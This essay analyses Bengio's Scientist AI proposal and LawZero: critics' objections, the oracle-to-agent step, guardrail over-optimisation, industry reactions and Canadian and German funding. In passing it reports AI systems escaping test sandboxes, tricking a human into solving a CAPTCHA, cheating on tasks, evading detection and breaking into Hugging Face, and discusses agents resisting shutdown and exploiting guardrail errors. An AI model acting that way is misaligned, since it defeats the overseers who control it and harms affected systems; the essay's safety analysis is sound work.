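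Another participant suggested that training a system to be less agentic might also make it less capable for the same computing power. A developer forced by competition to reach a certain level of capability would then have to use more computing power, and the larger system might be more agentic for that reason alone. Nobody in the discussion could say whether this increase would outweigh the reduction from training.

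LawZero's planned experiments would not answer this objection by themselves, because they compare models of the same size. LawZero would have to compare models of the same ability.

People associated with MIRI hold a more pessimistic general view. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers cannot make AIs into docile tools just by wanting to, and that AIs tend to become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective. One example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Another is an OpenAI model that found a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots.

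This general argument isn't a reply to Bengio, but it conflicts with his view of where the drives come from. He attributes them to training AI to imitate people and rewarding it for outcomes. If they come from being effective at hard problems, changing the training won't remove them. The examples don't show which explanation is right, because the companies trained those models with the methods Bengio wants to replace. They do show what those methods can produce, which he wouldn't dispute.

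### Does acting on advice make an agent?

The LessWrong discussion of the paper also returned to a question left over from 2012. One commenter wrote that the AI is an agent if people carry out the experiments it suggests or act on its advice in any way. A defender answered that whether a model is an agent depends on how people trained it, not on how they use it, and that Bengio's plan didn't involve training the model on the results of the experiments it proposed.

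Someone else compared the puzzle to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Some philosophers reply that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Similarly, a model and a certain way of using it might together be an agent even if the model alone is not.

mattmacdermott agreed that people could turn an oracle into an agent. He rejected what he took to be the stronger claim, that an oracle is either useless or as much of an agent as any other system. The worrying thing about a powerful agent, he argued, is that its outputs are selected to bring about a result even if people try to prevent it. What the agent tells people therefore has to depend on how they will respond. An oracle's answers depend only on something like truth.

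Suppose villagers ask whether their valley will flood this year. An agent that wants the valley empty will predict a flood if it expects them to believe it, and deny one if it knows they will do the opposite of what it tells them. An oracle that puts the chance at 30% will report 30% either way. If the villagers leave, that is their own decision, and if they build a dam next time, the oracle won't try to get around it.

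mattmacdermott set aside one exception in a footnote, the forecast that makes itself true, and it is a serious one for an oracle that everybody consults. If such an oracle gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, depositors will take out their money and the bank may well fail. If it gives 2%, they may stay calm and the bank survives. Either forecast could turn out to be well calibrated, so truth alone doesn't tell the oracle which one to give.

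Bengio's remedy is to ask about a world in which the forecast has no influence. Another LessWrong user, who wrote a long list of objections to the paper, replied that this would make the predictions less accurate for the real world. People want forecasts so that they can act on them, but the oracle would be describing a slightly different world in which nobody had acted on its forecast. The lost accuracy might be trivial for a question about chemistry, but for a question about banks it could be most of what the user wanted to know.

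Critics also asked whether an oracle whose only goal is to give true answers could still steer the world if people act directly on those answers, for example by asking it what code to put into a robot and then using that code. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a similar worry. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an AI agent to do the work. The post agrees with Yudkowsky's earlier writing on tool AI, but it also praises the short-term plan of training a model to foresee what might go wrong with a user's request.

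A person would still have to build the cancer agent, and could first ask Scientist AI how likely the agent was to cause harm. That is an advantage over a system that might lie. But Karnofsky's safeguard was that people would check the plan themselves. If they can't understand the plan, they can only ask the oracle that wrote it, and the safeguard then depends on whether the oracle is honest.

mattmacdermott's narrower point survives all this. If developers succeed in building the oracle as specified, acting on its advice doesn't give it the trait that makes agents frightening. The critics' practical point survives too, because he conceded it. He said that putting an oracle in a loop with its environment could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as reinforcement learning over long periods. He was much less worried about oracles that only write plans, and the commenter he was answering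 thought that plausible but uncertain.

### Bengio's agent

In April 2026 Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his way of communicating the idea "could have been better". He then described a system much like the loop that mattmacdermott had warned about. A program would ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use the answers to decide what to do. Bengio said that anyone with an honest predictor could produce a policy (a rule for choosing actions) just by asking it such questions.

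In an invented example, a firm wants to cut the cost of its computer storage. Renegotiating the contract has a 60% chance of cutting the cost and would almost certainly do no harm, so the chance of meeting both goals is about 60%. Deleting old backups has a 95% chance of cutting the cost, but only a 40% chance of doing so without losing something important, so its chance of meeting both goals is at most 40%. The program therefore renegotiates the contract.

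An oracle can be turned into an agent by always taking the action it rates highest, as a chess player would by always playing a classifier's top-rated move. Wiblin reminded Bengio that critics had once objected that this would be too easy to do. Bengio confirmed that he now planned to do something like it while keeping the oracle's safety properties. In February 2025, he and his co-authors had listed a similar procedure as a danger, but they were describing an agent without a guardrail, and the new agent would have one.

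Bengio has conceded a good deal. The critics were right that the step from oracle to agent is short, and nobody can now defend Scientist AI by saying that it is far from being an agent. He also conceded much of Gwern's argument when he said that the world was demanding and building agents. Wiblin says the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI, until recently, was that the world wants agents and Scientist AI wasn't one. If the new design works, it answers that objection.

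It does less to answer raymond d, who doubted that the safeguards would hold against superhuman abilities. An agent searches through many possible actions and will tend to find the ones that the guardrail has misjudged, a problem that a question-and-answer system largely avoids. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 plans, and the guardrail wrongly passes ten of them as safe. An agent that picked at random would choose one of those ten once in a thousand tries. But if the ten are ruthless plans that work unusually well, an agent that looks for the most effective plan will choose one of them nearly every time.

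Bengio has acknowledged this problem, which he called over-optimisation. He said that a very smart policy trained separately from its guardrail could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, much as people find prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. He considers the fully adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail will ever be perfect.

His solution is for one developer to train the policy and the guardrail together as a single neural network that answers questions about actions and about harm. The developer can then avoid pushing the policy towards plans where the guardrail is unsure. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and could reject a question when that estimate was low.

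This is a reasonable answer for a developer who follows the whole recipe, but it doesn't cover LawZero's first planned use, in which companies attach the predictor to agents they have already trained by other methods. The policy and the guardrail are then trained separately, which Bengio considers vulnerable if the agent is much smarter than the guardrail. He described this first version as a way to reduce the risk and buy time, and said it wasn't the full answer.

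Bengio objects to companies using an agent's own model to monitor it, yet his joint design would also use one network as both the agent and its guardrail. He would reply that his training makes the network honest, while the companies' models may not be. But if the training fails to do this, the agent and its guardrail will probably fail together.

Safety then depends on whether the predictor is honest and stays honest when a program searches its answers for the best action. Bengio says the same kind of mathematics covers the predictor and the agent, and that either would have an exponentially small chance of achieving a goal that is both harmful and difficult. The theory paper he was about to publish dealt with the predictor. He said the work on the agent was more recent and that he hadn't talked about it much.

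The ban that Bengio proposed in 2023 exempted autonomous systems proven safe, and an agentic Scientist AI would be his own candidate for that exemption. He told 80,000 Hours that he was promising a vanishingly small probability that the AI would do something bad of its own accord, not a 100% guarantee.

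## AI companies, accelerationists and those who doubt the danger

LawZero can do the mathematics without the AI companies, but it hopes they will add its guardrail to the agents they already sell, and it may later need one of them to pay for a full-scale model. The companies appear to have said little, if anything, about Scientist AI in public. When Wiblin asked Bengio on 80,000 Hours why they weren't investing in it, Bengio drew on private conversations with people at the leading companies. Neither cited a public statement for or against it by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

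The companies' silence doesn't show that they reject the proposal. Their researchers may have studied the papers and found them unconvincing, or may never have read them, and some could be testing the idea privately. The nearest thing to a reply from a senior industry figure came from Yann LeCun in February 2026. He had left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist a few months earlier, so his view doesn't represent Meta's.

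### Why the companies build agents

At its launch, LawZero contrasted its design with "uncontrolled agentic AI systems". AI companies describe such systems by the work they will do. According to TIME, firms such as OpenAI and Google want to create virtual employees that can do practically any job a human can, which the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has justified the effort by saying that AGI might help address climate change and disease.

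In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis also treated the next wave of agents as a stress test for society before far more powerful systems arrive, which he expected around 2030 and possibly in 2029. He told Fast Company Middle East that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, "was an agent", and so were the company's earlier programs for Atari games. An AI without agency would therefore be a departure for DeepMind.

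Bengio calls this a false choice. He told TIME that people don't need agents to get the benefits of AI, and that a cure for cancer wouldn't be worth having if another version of the same AI went rogue and killed billions with biological weapons. His reply works better for medicine than for office work. A predictor could help to find a drug while people ran the trials, but it can't process invoices on its own. By April 2026 he had accepted that people wanted agents and was offering to make safe ones.

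He has also described the companies' motives less kindly. At Davos in 2025, Goldman reports, he said that companies could "make the fast buck" with agents, and he called the pressure to automate work and cut costs irresistible. Hassabis has also acknowledged pressure, saying in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He later described the "most voracious competition in tech history", though he thought Google struck the balance better than anyone else.

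Bengio told Goldman that many leaders of the major labs share his concerns, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. Wiblin, who said he was reading between the lines, took Anthropic's view to be that what it expects to do probably ought to be illegal, but that others would do it more dangerously if it held back. These are outsiders' summaries, and Anthropic might well phrase it differently. On this reasoning, a company could admire Scientist AI and still refuse to move many people onto it, because it would lose the influence it thinks it needs if it fell behind.

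Wiblin also gave a reason why safety researchers might prefer to improve existing methods. If the present course carried a 50% chance of disaster and fixing its worst mistakes cut that to 10%, the risk would fall by 40 percentage points. Going from 10% to zero with a better design would remove only 10 more. Bengio joked that the second step was infinitely better on a logarithmic scale, then said that people should do both.

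Bengio could have made a stronger argument from the numbers. If fixing mistakes only brought the risk down to 40%, removing the remaining 40 points would be the larger gain. He has reasons to expect something like that, since a model that recognises a test can appear fixed when it isn't. A researcher who trusts the present methods more than he does, or who doubts that Scientist AI would work, should still spend most of their time on the first step, fixing mistakes.

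### Bengio's account of their inattention

Bengio thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than today's models as well as safer. Wiblin was "a little bit sceptical", reasoning that if that were true, the companies would be putting more money and people into it.

Bengio didn't think the companies really understood what he was doing, and he added, "to their credit", that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also said, from his talks with people inside the leading companies, that they were so focused on staying competitive that they attended only to small changes to their current methods. Trying a different approach would mean investing in new code and reassigning people. He thought they had the money but not the mental focus, and he blamed competition rather than bad will.

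This is Bengio's account, and as a founder whose idea no company has taken up, he would probably prefer it to the alternative, that the companies considered the idea and weren't impressed. But LeCun has told a similar story. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he began work on his own alternative to language models inside Meta, with support from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Conditions became less favourable as Meta concentrated on catching up with its rivals, and LeCun left to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. In a New York Times interview reported in *„Este un dezastru* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, he complained of a herd effect in Silicon Valley that leaves little room for other approaches. LeCun also has a company to promote, but he and Bengio disagree about nearly everything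 else in this debate, which makes their agreement here somewhat more credible.

AMI Labs' later fundraising supports Wiblin's side. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion, about thirty times the $35 million that LawZero had received from philanthropy by that spring. So investors will fund a very different approach if they expect it to produce more capable AI. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a nonprofit can't offer investors a return, but Nvidia and Eric Schmidt have backed both organizations.

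Wiblin's inference also has a weak point. Companies would rush to adopt a better design only once they had reason to believe it was better, and nobody had yet built a Scientist AI large enough to show that. Their lack of interest in April 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how capable the design would be, though it more strongly suggests that Bengio's papers and talks hadn't persuaded them to test it themselves.

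He had said that the companies ignored the theory because they were too busy and hadn't seen the mathematics. He and his colleagues published it in June 2026, so if the companies still ignore it, only the first of those reasons could apply.

Wiblin suggested looking for a company that was already losing, since it might leap ahead if Scientist AI succeeded. A leading firm that moved 20% of its staff onto the project would fall behind its main competitor if it failed. Bengio found this plausible, but neither of them named a candidate.

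Wiblin also worried that the companies were working so frantically that they might not notice even very good experimental results. Bengio shared the worry and said the best he could do was give them enough evidence to pay attention. He hoped that public concern would add pressure through governments and legal liability. In the meantime he is relying on the guardrail, partly because a company could add it without overhauling anything. He expected the first buyers to be in fields such as banking and the military, where one disastrous action by an unreliable agent could do more harm than losing some capability.

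### Bengio and OpenAI researchers on one programme

Bengio has had at least one public opportunity to present the idea alongside people from a leading AI company. On 2 December 2025, he was one of four speakers at a tutorial at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Two of the others, Mitchell Gordon and Adam Kalai, listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and Gordon also listed MIT. In the slides in *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), Bengio has 20 minutes for "A Safety Argument for the Scientist AI", and Gordon and Kalai have 35 minutes each.

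Bengio told the audience that an AI can cause harm only if it has both the ability and the intention. He said future AIs will certainly have the ability, so he wanted to remove the intention. He then tried to measure a system's agency by how unlikely random actions would be to achieve the same result. For example, winning a game of Go takes around 100 well-chosen moves. If a random player has a 1% chance of picking a good move each time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. This is about the chance of tossing 664 heads in a row, so he gave Go-playing an agency score of about 664.

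Harming many people against their will would take many more coordinated actions, because the victims would resist. Bengio concluded that dangerous agents are extremely rare among the predictors that training could produce. He granted that training can find such rare agents when it is designed to, as with Go programs, but argued that training aimed at a predictor without goals wouldn't produce a dangerous one along the way.

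Neither OpenAI researcher mentioned Scientist AI in his slides. Gordon spoke about how to reflect people's differing values and about an OpenAI experiment that collected public views on how its models should behave. Kalai covered evaluation and oversight, and some of his material bears directly on Bengio's proposal.

One example is the confident false statements that models make. Kalai blamed the tests that companies use to compare models. Most of them mark "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a model that is 20% sure of an answer scores better by guessing. If "I don't know" earned 30% credit, the same model would score better by not guessing. Kalai proposed changing the scoring of existing tests and telling the model in each question how much credit "I don't know" would earn. Bengio wants the same honesty about uncertainty but would change what the model learns from the start. Kalai's fix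 is the kind of small change to the recipe that Bengio says the companies have room for, and it would cost them far less than Bengio's approach.

Kalai and Bengio were closer on leaks of private data. Kalai preferred to design a system so that leaks were impossible, as good encryption does, and to rely on monitoring only if that failed. Bengio could have used Kalai's slide on this to argue for AI that is safe by design.

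Kalai also raised a problem for the guardrail. Even a superintelligent overseer may be unable to detect some harmful outputs, such as code with a hidden security flaw. If so, an honest predictor couldn't find the flaw either. At best, it could report uncertainty and let the guardrail block the code, along with a lot of harmless code it was equally uncertain about. Kalai suggested addressing this with a method that draws on several language models at once.

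Researchers with posts at OpenAI were willing to share the tutorial's programme with Bengio, which is little evidence of what OpenAI thinks of his design. The half-hour panel at the end might have brought out their opinions, but the panellists were Bengio and four researchers from universities and the UK AI Security Institute.

### LeCun's opposite recommendation

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, is the best-known critic to have responded directly to the proposal. In February 2026, after Bengio told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI should make predictions without any goal, LeCun wrote a short post opposing the idea. A blogger copied what appears to be the full text into *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026).

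In the post, LeCun rejects "the whole premise" because he doesn't think a system can do anything useful without an objective. He agrees with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but for the opposite reason. He thinks they are dangerous because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. He therefore wants engineers to build AI systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, within safety guardrails, an approach he calls objective-driven AI.

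Part of the disagreement between LeCun and Bengio is over the word "objective". Scientist AI is trained with the objective of explaining the data well, and Bengio has never said otherwise. He wants to avoid a system that prefers some states of the world to others. If LeCun means that training needs an objective, they agree. If he means that a useful system must want something to happen in the world, Wiblin's weather model is a counterexample, because farmers find it useful. LeCun could reply that the model is useful only because farmers have goals. That's true, and Bengio's 2023 version also relied on people to supply the goals.

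The two designs have also moved closer together. The safe agent that Bengio described in April 2026 sounds a lot like goals within guardrails. At AMI Labs, LeCun is building world models, which learn from reality and predict what happens next so that a system can choose the best action. Both designs would have one part that predicts consequences and another that uses the predictions to act.

They still disagree about how much can go wrong with such a system. LeCun writes in his post that it must fulfil its goal and obey its constraints "by construction", but he doesn't explain how engineers would write the constraints. Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch a medicine and not to harm anyone. The robot has to predict whether taking the last packet from the shelf will harm the neighbour who also needs it, and the rule works only if that prediction is right. Bengio has worked mostly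 on whether people could trust the prediction. LeCun appears to regard this as ordinary engineering. He has compared the future safety of such systems to that of aircraft, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, and expects careful engineering and regulation to make the systems safe.

### LeCun on the danger itself

Most of LeCun's criticism of Bengio is about Bengio's warnings rather than Scientist AI. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* describes an argument the two had on Facebook in October 2023, after LeCun asked experts who didn't believe in the threat of extinction to speak up. LeCun's main argument is that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate. ThePrint reported him saying that humans want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines will want to only if people build that desire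 into them, which he said they won't. The Decoder quoted him telling an interviewer that people would stay at the top of the food chain even if AI became far more capable than they are.

LeCun's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever machine will naturally seek power. Bengio's argument doesn't depend on that idea, because he expects capable agents to resist being switched off whatever their goals are. LeCun would have to show that his guardrails prevent this resistance too, and his claim that people won't build in bad drives doesn't show that. If Bengio is right that developers can't fully choose the goals a model learns, their good intentions aren't enough to prevent it.

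LeCun's second argument is that there is nothing to control yet. He has compared calls for urgent work on controlling superhuman AI to a demand in 1925 for rules to make transatlantic jets safe, before the turbojet was invented. Jets became very safe through decades of gradual improvement, without any special method. He said researchers need the beginnings of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before they worry about machines smarter than people.

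He still holds a low opinion of language models. "AI sucks," he told an audience at Brown University (2026) that April, because systems that handle language fool people into thinking they are smart when they are "completely helpless" in the physical world. Some industry leaders have agreed with part of this. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January, Hassabis said today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AI, and LeCun said language models would never reach it.

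The comparison with aircraft supports LeCun only if AI fails as early aircraft did, in separate crashes that engineers can learn from. Bengio fears a failure that would leave no chance to learn. LeCun's calm also can't rest mainly on a belief that human-level AI is far off, because Digital Watch reports that he expected it within five to ten years, probably from a design other than today's language models. An AI's helplessness in the physical world is also little reassurance when its target is a computer network.

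In an October interview with Fortune, LeCun blamed the year's rogue-agent incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, on leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments in which companies run their tests. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports this explanation and takes its title from LeCun's view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's view of the larger danger.

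A few weeks earlier, Bengio had argued that the incidents were cases of misalignment, AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, and that managing the risk required more than cybersecurity. Both accounts can be correct, because a leak explains how the agents got out but not why they were trying to cheat on their tasks and avoid detection, which is what worries Bengio. LeCun's remedy is to build better sandboxes. Bengio expects sandboxes to contain agents for less and less time, because agents that look for gaps will get better at finding them. One test would be whether similar behaviour continues inside sandboxes that agents can't escape.

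Each side also explains the other's views psychologically. Bengio told Goldman that people in AI companies suffer from "motivated cognition", meaning they avoid thoughts that threaten their view of who they are. He says he did this too, paying little attention until 2023 to arguments about loss of control that he had known for more than a decade, because he believed the danger was far off and wanted to feel good about his work. Wiblin objected that sceptics similarly say people like him and Bengio have read too much science fiction, an explanation he finds unpersuasive. Bengio agreed that the only honest course was to take the sceptics' arguments one at a time.

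### Does "scientist" make software sound human?

Other critics think the proposal's name reveals the problem with it. Gerard Sans, a software developer and blogger, wrote *From Scientist AI to AGI Mythology* in response to Bengio's TIME essay about Scientist AI. He argues that Bengio treats software as a character in a moral drama, first a deceiver and then an honest scientist. According to Sans, a language model predicts the next piece of text and has no stable self that could want or intend anything, and it no more lies than a dictionary does. He says that when an output looks deceptive, the prompt has led the model to that kind of text.

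Sans also complains that the essay doesn't describe the model's architecture, how to train it or how to judge whether it worked, and doesn't explain why the model would avoid the faults Bengio sees in other systems. He objects to the claim that more computing power would make the system safer.

This is a reasonable criticism of a magazine essay, but Bengio and his co-authors had already answered some of it in their February 2025 paper, which sets out the components and the training objective. The claim about computing power comes from the same theory, in which more computing should bring the real network closer to the ideal calculation. That describes where training is heading, but a user would want to know how close a network of a given size has got.

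The charge of humanising AI is harder to settle. Bengio can describe the core of his design without the word "scientist", as a calculation of how probable a statement is given the data. "Honest" then means that the system reports the probability the calculation supports. But he chose the name and modelled the system on an idealised human scientist, so critics can reply that real scientists have goals, such as finding cures, winning prizes and being right before their rivals. A name such as "probability estimator" would have avoided that argument, though it might have attracted less funding.

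Sans is less convincing when he says that current models can't plan well enough to pursue complicated goals of their own. He was relying on research from 2024, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 could evidently carry out a long series of steps. It matters little to Hugging Face whether "deception" is the right word for what they did.

His strongest point is that talk of AIs with their own intentions can excuse the people responsible for them. If an AI deceives people, he says, we should ask who built the incentives that reward deception and who let it act unsupervised. He would focus on present harms such as biased algorithms, poor data and the loss of creative rights, and address them through open methods and legal accountability. Bengio also blames the companies' training incentives, but he would add that accountability after the fact is no use for a harm that nobody survives.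 The two disagree about whether such a harm is likely.

### Accelerationists

It's harder to say where accelerationists stand on Scientist AI. LeCun and Sans don't represent them well. Both think the talk of catastrophe is overblown, but LeCun thinks regulation has a part in making AI safe, and Sans wants rules for the harms AI already causes. Neither view requires developing AI as fast as possible.

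An accelerationist's reaction would probably depend on which of Bengio's proposals they were answering. His 2023 call to ban powerful autonomous systems and his late-2026 call to halt the advance directly oppose what accelerationists want. A guardrail that companies could choose to install wouldn't slow anyone down much, and if Scientist AI turned out to be more capable, an accelerationist should want it sooner. Even then, they would have a good reason to be wary, because Bengio hopes such a design will make strict rules easier to impose.

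## Governments and international reports

Bengio hopes governments will regulate AI more firmly once a safe and competitive design exists. They would first have to take an interest in the design. A government or international body can mention Scientist AI, recommend it, fund it or require it by law, in increasing order of commitment. People easily confuse these, for instance by mistaking a friendly article on a United Nations website for UN policy. Canada and Germany went from mentioning the design to funding it within seven months in 2026, but requiring it by law would be a much bigger step.

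### International reports

About thirty governments back the International AI Safety Report, which they set up to summarise what scientists know about the most capable AI systems and their risks. It doesn't make policy recommendations, so it can describe AI without agency as a line of research but can't recommend that governments adopt it.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, a month before he and his colleagues published the Scientist AI proposal. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, and a second edition in February 2026. About a hundred experts contribute, and a panel nominated by governments advises them, so Bengio can't decide its contents alone. Still, a passage in the report that favoured the proposal and a favourable paper by Bengio wouldn't be two independent opinions.

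The Singapore Consensus, which Bengio co-wrote, is a list of priorities for AI safety research that came out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025. It covers how to build trustworthy systems, assess their risks and control them after release. Scientist AI fits under the first of these, and its use as a guardrail fits under the third. The list may persuade funders to support the whole field, but it binds no government, and a funder could follow it without giving LawZero anything.

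*Beyond AGI*, an article from United Nations University, summarises the February 2025 paper for general readers and calls the idea a "pragmatic path" to the benefits of AI. In one of the article's examples, a medical AI recommends a risky treatment to meet a quota, and Scientist AI detects that the recommendation doesn't fit the clinical evidence and blocks it. The university is the UN's research and teaching institution, and its articles don't commit the UN or its member states.

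The article ends by saying that the paper lacks a detailed method, which makes it hard to judge whether the design is feasible, and that the paper doesn't fully deal with real problems that need goal-directed behaviour. Bengio has since partly addressed both reservations with the June 2026 theory paper and his plan for a safe agent.

According to the article, the paper also recommends three policies. Governments should require non-agentic designs for high-stakes uses such as healthcare and finance. They should move research money from agents to Bayesian methods and to tools that show how a model reaches its answers. They should also sign treaties, similar to those against the spread of nuclear weapons, that stop any country from building a superintelligent agent on its own. The article attributes these recommendations to the paper rather than making them itself, so it is best classed as a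 favourable mention.

The first of these policies would now conflict with Bengio's plans, because a hospital or bank limited to non-agentic AI couldn't use the safe agent he hopes to build. Such an institution would also have little use for his guardrail, since it would have no agents to monitor. The rule he prefers, under which developers must satisfy independent scientists that a system is safe, would allow a safe agent.

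### From a mention to public money

Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI on 14 February 2026, alongside the Munich Security Conference. It mostly covered computing infrastructure, research, commercial use and training. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the ministers also discussed working with organisations that develop safe-by-design AI, including LawZero. The declaration called this work a "potential area for future cooperation" and committed no money to it.

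Five days later, The Globe and Mail wrote that LawZero and Canada's government had signed a letter of intent and were discussing more than $100 million. LawZero couldn't yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa or in total, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. Solomon told The Logic that safety research "cannot be an afterthought" and that Canada needed its own infrastructure to support it.

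In April Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero was negotiating with governments and that he was "pretty confident" of having hundreds of millions of dollars soon. On 16 September, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero.

LawZero didn't say how the two countries would divide the cost. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* that Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, which it converted to more than C$160 million. The total is slightly above the official maximum, probably because of rounding or a different exchange rate. In either case, each country is paying about half.

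BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* says that LawZero has "secured" the money, but LawZero's announcement describes a commitment of "up to" a set amount and gives no payment schedule or conditions. If the governments pay in instalments that depend on results, LawZero will have a reason to prioritize whatever it can demonstrate soonest, probably a guardrail made from an existing model. If payment doesn't depend on results, LawZero can spend more of the money on models trained from scratch, which take longer but are the only ones that could have the mathematical guarantees.

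LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and build a dedicated computing centre in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. In February, it told The Globe and Mail that the "vast majority" of its spending would go on computing. LawZero had about 30 employees at the time and said it wanted more than 100 within a year.

The public commitment is roughly six times what LawZero had raised from philanthropy. It should cover Bengio's planned proof of concept, but not the full-scale model. Canada and Germany are therefore paying for evidence meant to persuade a later funder to pay for the full-scale model. That funder could be a company or the same two governments.

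In September LawZero listed Canada and Germany as its only government backers, so Quebec and the European Union don't appear to have contributed.

The money raises a question about LawZero's independence. BetaKit reports that LawZero chose to be a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". If it receives the full sum, two governments will have provided most of its funding. Even without bad intentions, a minister who has to justify the expense might want a product for local industry before the research is ready.

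LawZero has some protection from political pressure. Its board is independent, and the politicians on its advisory council, Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and Stefan Löfven of Sweden, are former prime ministers. Two governments provide its public funding in roughly equal shares, so if either withdrew, LawZero would still have about half of it.

### Why Canada and Germany are paying

In LawZero's announcement, the ministers mostly gave national reasons for the funding. Solomon spoke of "homegrown innovation" and AI built "on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, mentioned jobs and domestic capacity. Wildberger said the project would strengthen both countries' technological sovereignty, meaning their ability to manage without foreign suppliers. None of them mentioned the risk of human extinction, Bengio's main reason for starting the project.

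Only Wildberger said much about the design. He called it mathematically grounded and an alternative to agents that people might not be able to control. He also said that it works "purely on the basis of facts", which is too simple. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that on most topics people care about, such as psychology, history and politics, there are almost no verified facts to train on, so the system would have to judge what people have claimed. The verified facts mainly teach it the difference between "this is so" and "somebody said this is so".

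Suppose a German ministry asks whether a pension reform will lead to strikes. Scientist AI would estimate a probability from union statements, newspaper articles and the history of earlier reforms, and that probability might well be close to 50%. A minister who expects an objective scientist to settle the question could be disappointed, even if the system works as Bengio intends.

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* helps to explain Ottawa's interest. It names Bengio among the Canadian researchers behind modern AI, and its main concern is that Canadians invented much of the technology but make little use of it. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and the government wants 60% to use it by 2034. Distrust is one obstacle. In a study the strategy cites, Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and half of Canadians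 see it as a threat to humanity.

The strategy therefore presents safety as the way to get people to adopt AI. A reliable Canadian system would fit this plan even if nobody in the government worried about losing control of AI.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he had talked to at least a dozen governments in the previous year. He said their biggest mistake was to imagine future AI as a slightly better version of today's AI, and so to concentrate on deploying it to raise productivity. In his view, even a 10% chance that AI would soon rival humans and become a tool of absolute power should alarm politicians.

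He has found it hard to change their minds. Newspaper articles and television interviews don't work, he said, because most people can't quite believe that a machine could have goals nobody chose. A few people understand at once, but with most it takes hours of conversation, almost one to one, in which they can raise objections and hear the answers.

For now, it makes little difference to LawZero why a government funds it. The reason would matter if Scientist AI turned out to be safe but less capable than American models. A government that wants more businesses to use AI would then be tempted to buy an American model and stop funding LawZero, while one that fears losing control of AI would have a reason to continue.

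Official safety bodies have also worked with Bengio without funding his design. Canada's AI safety institute pledged $1 million to a research project run by its British counterpart, and Bengio joined the project's advisory board, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The project supports AI safety research in general, offering researchers grants, computing power and access to venture capital. The pledge is far smaller than the amount Canada has promised LawZero.

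### A coalition of middle powers

Bengio would like governments to do more than fund a nonprofit. He proposes a treaty group whose members would develop AI jointly for everyone's benefit. Companies could do much of the work, but governments would make the decisions.

His main reason is that he doesn't trust any single company or government with that much power. If ten governments have to decide together, one that turns bad can't easily take over the system. The treaty would include verification, so that members could check that everyone was keeping to it even if they didn't trust each other. Under his plan, countries that aren't democracies would be admitted later, until the group covered the whole world. He compared this to the hopes of the designers of the United Nations, and added that those principles had been lost and perhaps had never worked.

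The coalition's first members would probably be middle powers, countries with money and talent but no leading AI company. Bengio borrowed an argument from Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who had told the Davos meeting that such countries are either at the table or on the menu. Bengio argued that an unusually reliable AI would give them a say.

Wiblin worried that members might oppress outsiders or that one of them might seize control. He also pointed out that governments don't always represent their citizens, so twenty leaders might use the system against their own people to stay in power. He said a company might do less damage because at least it doesn't have its own military yet.

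The coalition's voting rules can deal with some of this. Suppose it has ten members, and any use of its most powerful system needs seven votes. Up to three corrupt governments could then neither use the system on their own nor stop the other seven from using it. But if seven members agree to use the system to force trade terms on a country outside the group, the rule doesn't protect that country. Requiring all ten votes would protect outsiders a little better, but any member could then block every use, including a response to an emergency.

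Bengio's safeguards of a clear mission and democratic founding members would make abuse less likely at first. They wouldn't protect countries outside the group if the founding democracies elected different leaders, and those countries would have no vote in the elections. His plan to eventually admit the whole world would solve that problem, but it would let in governments he'd be reluctant to trust at the start.

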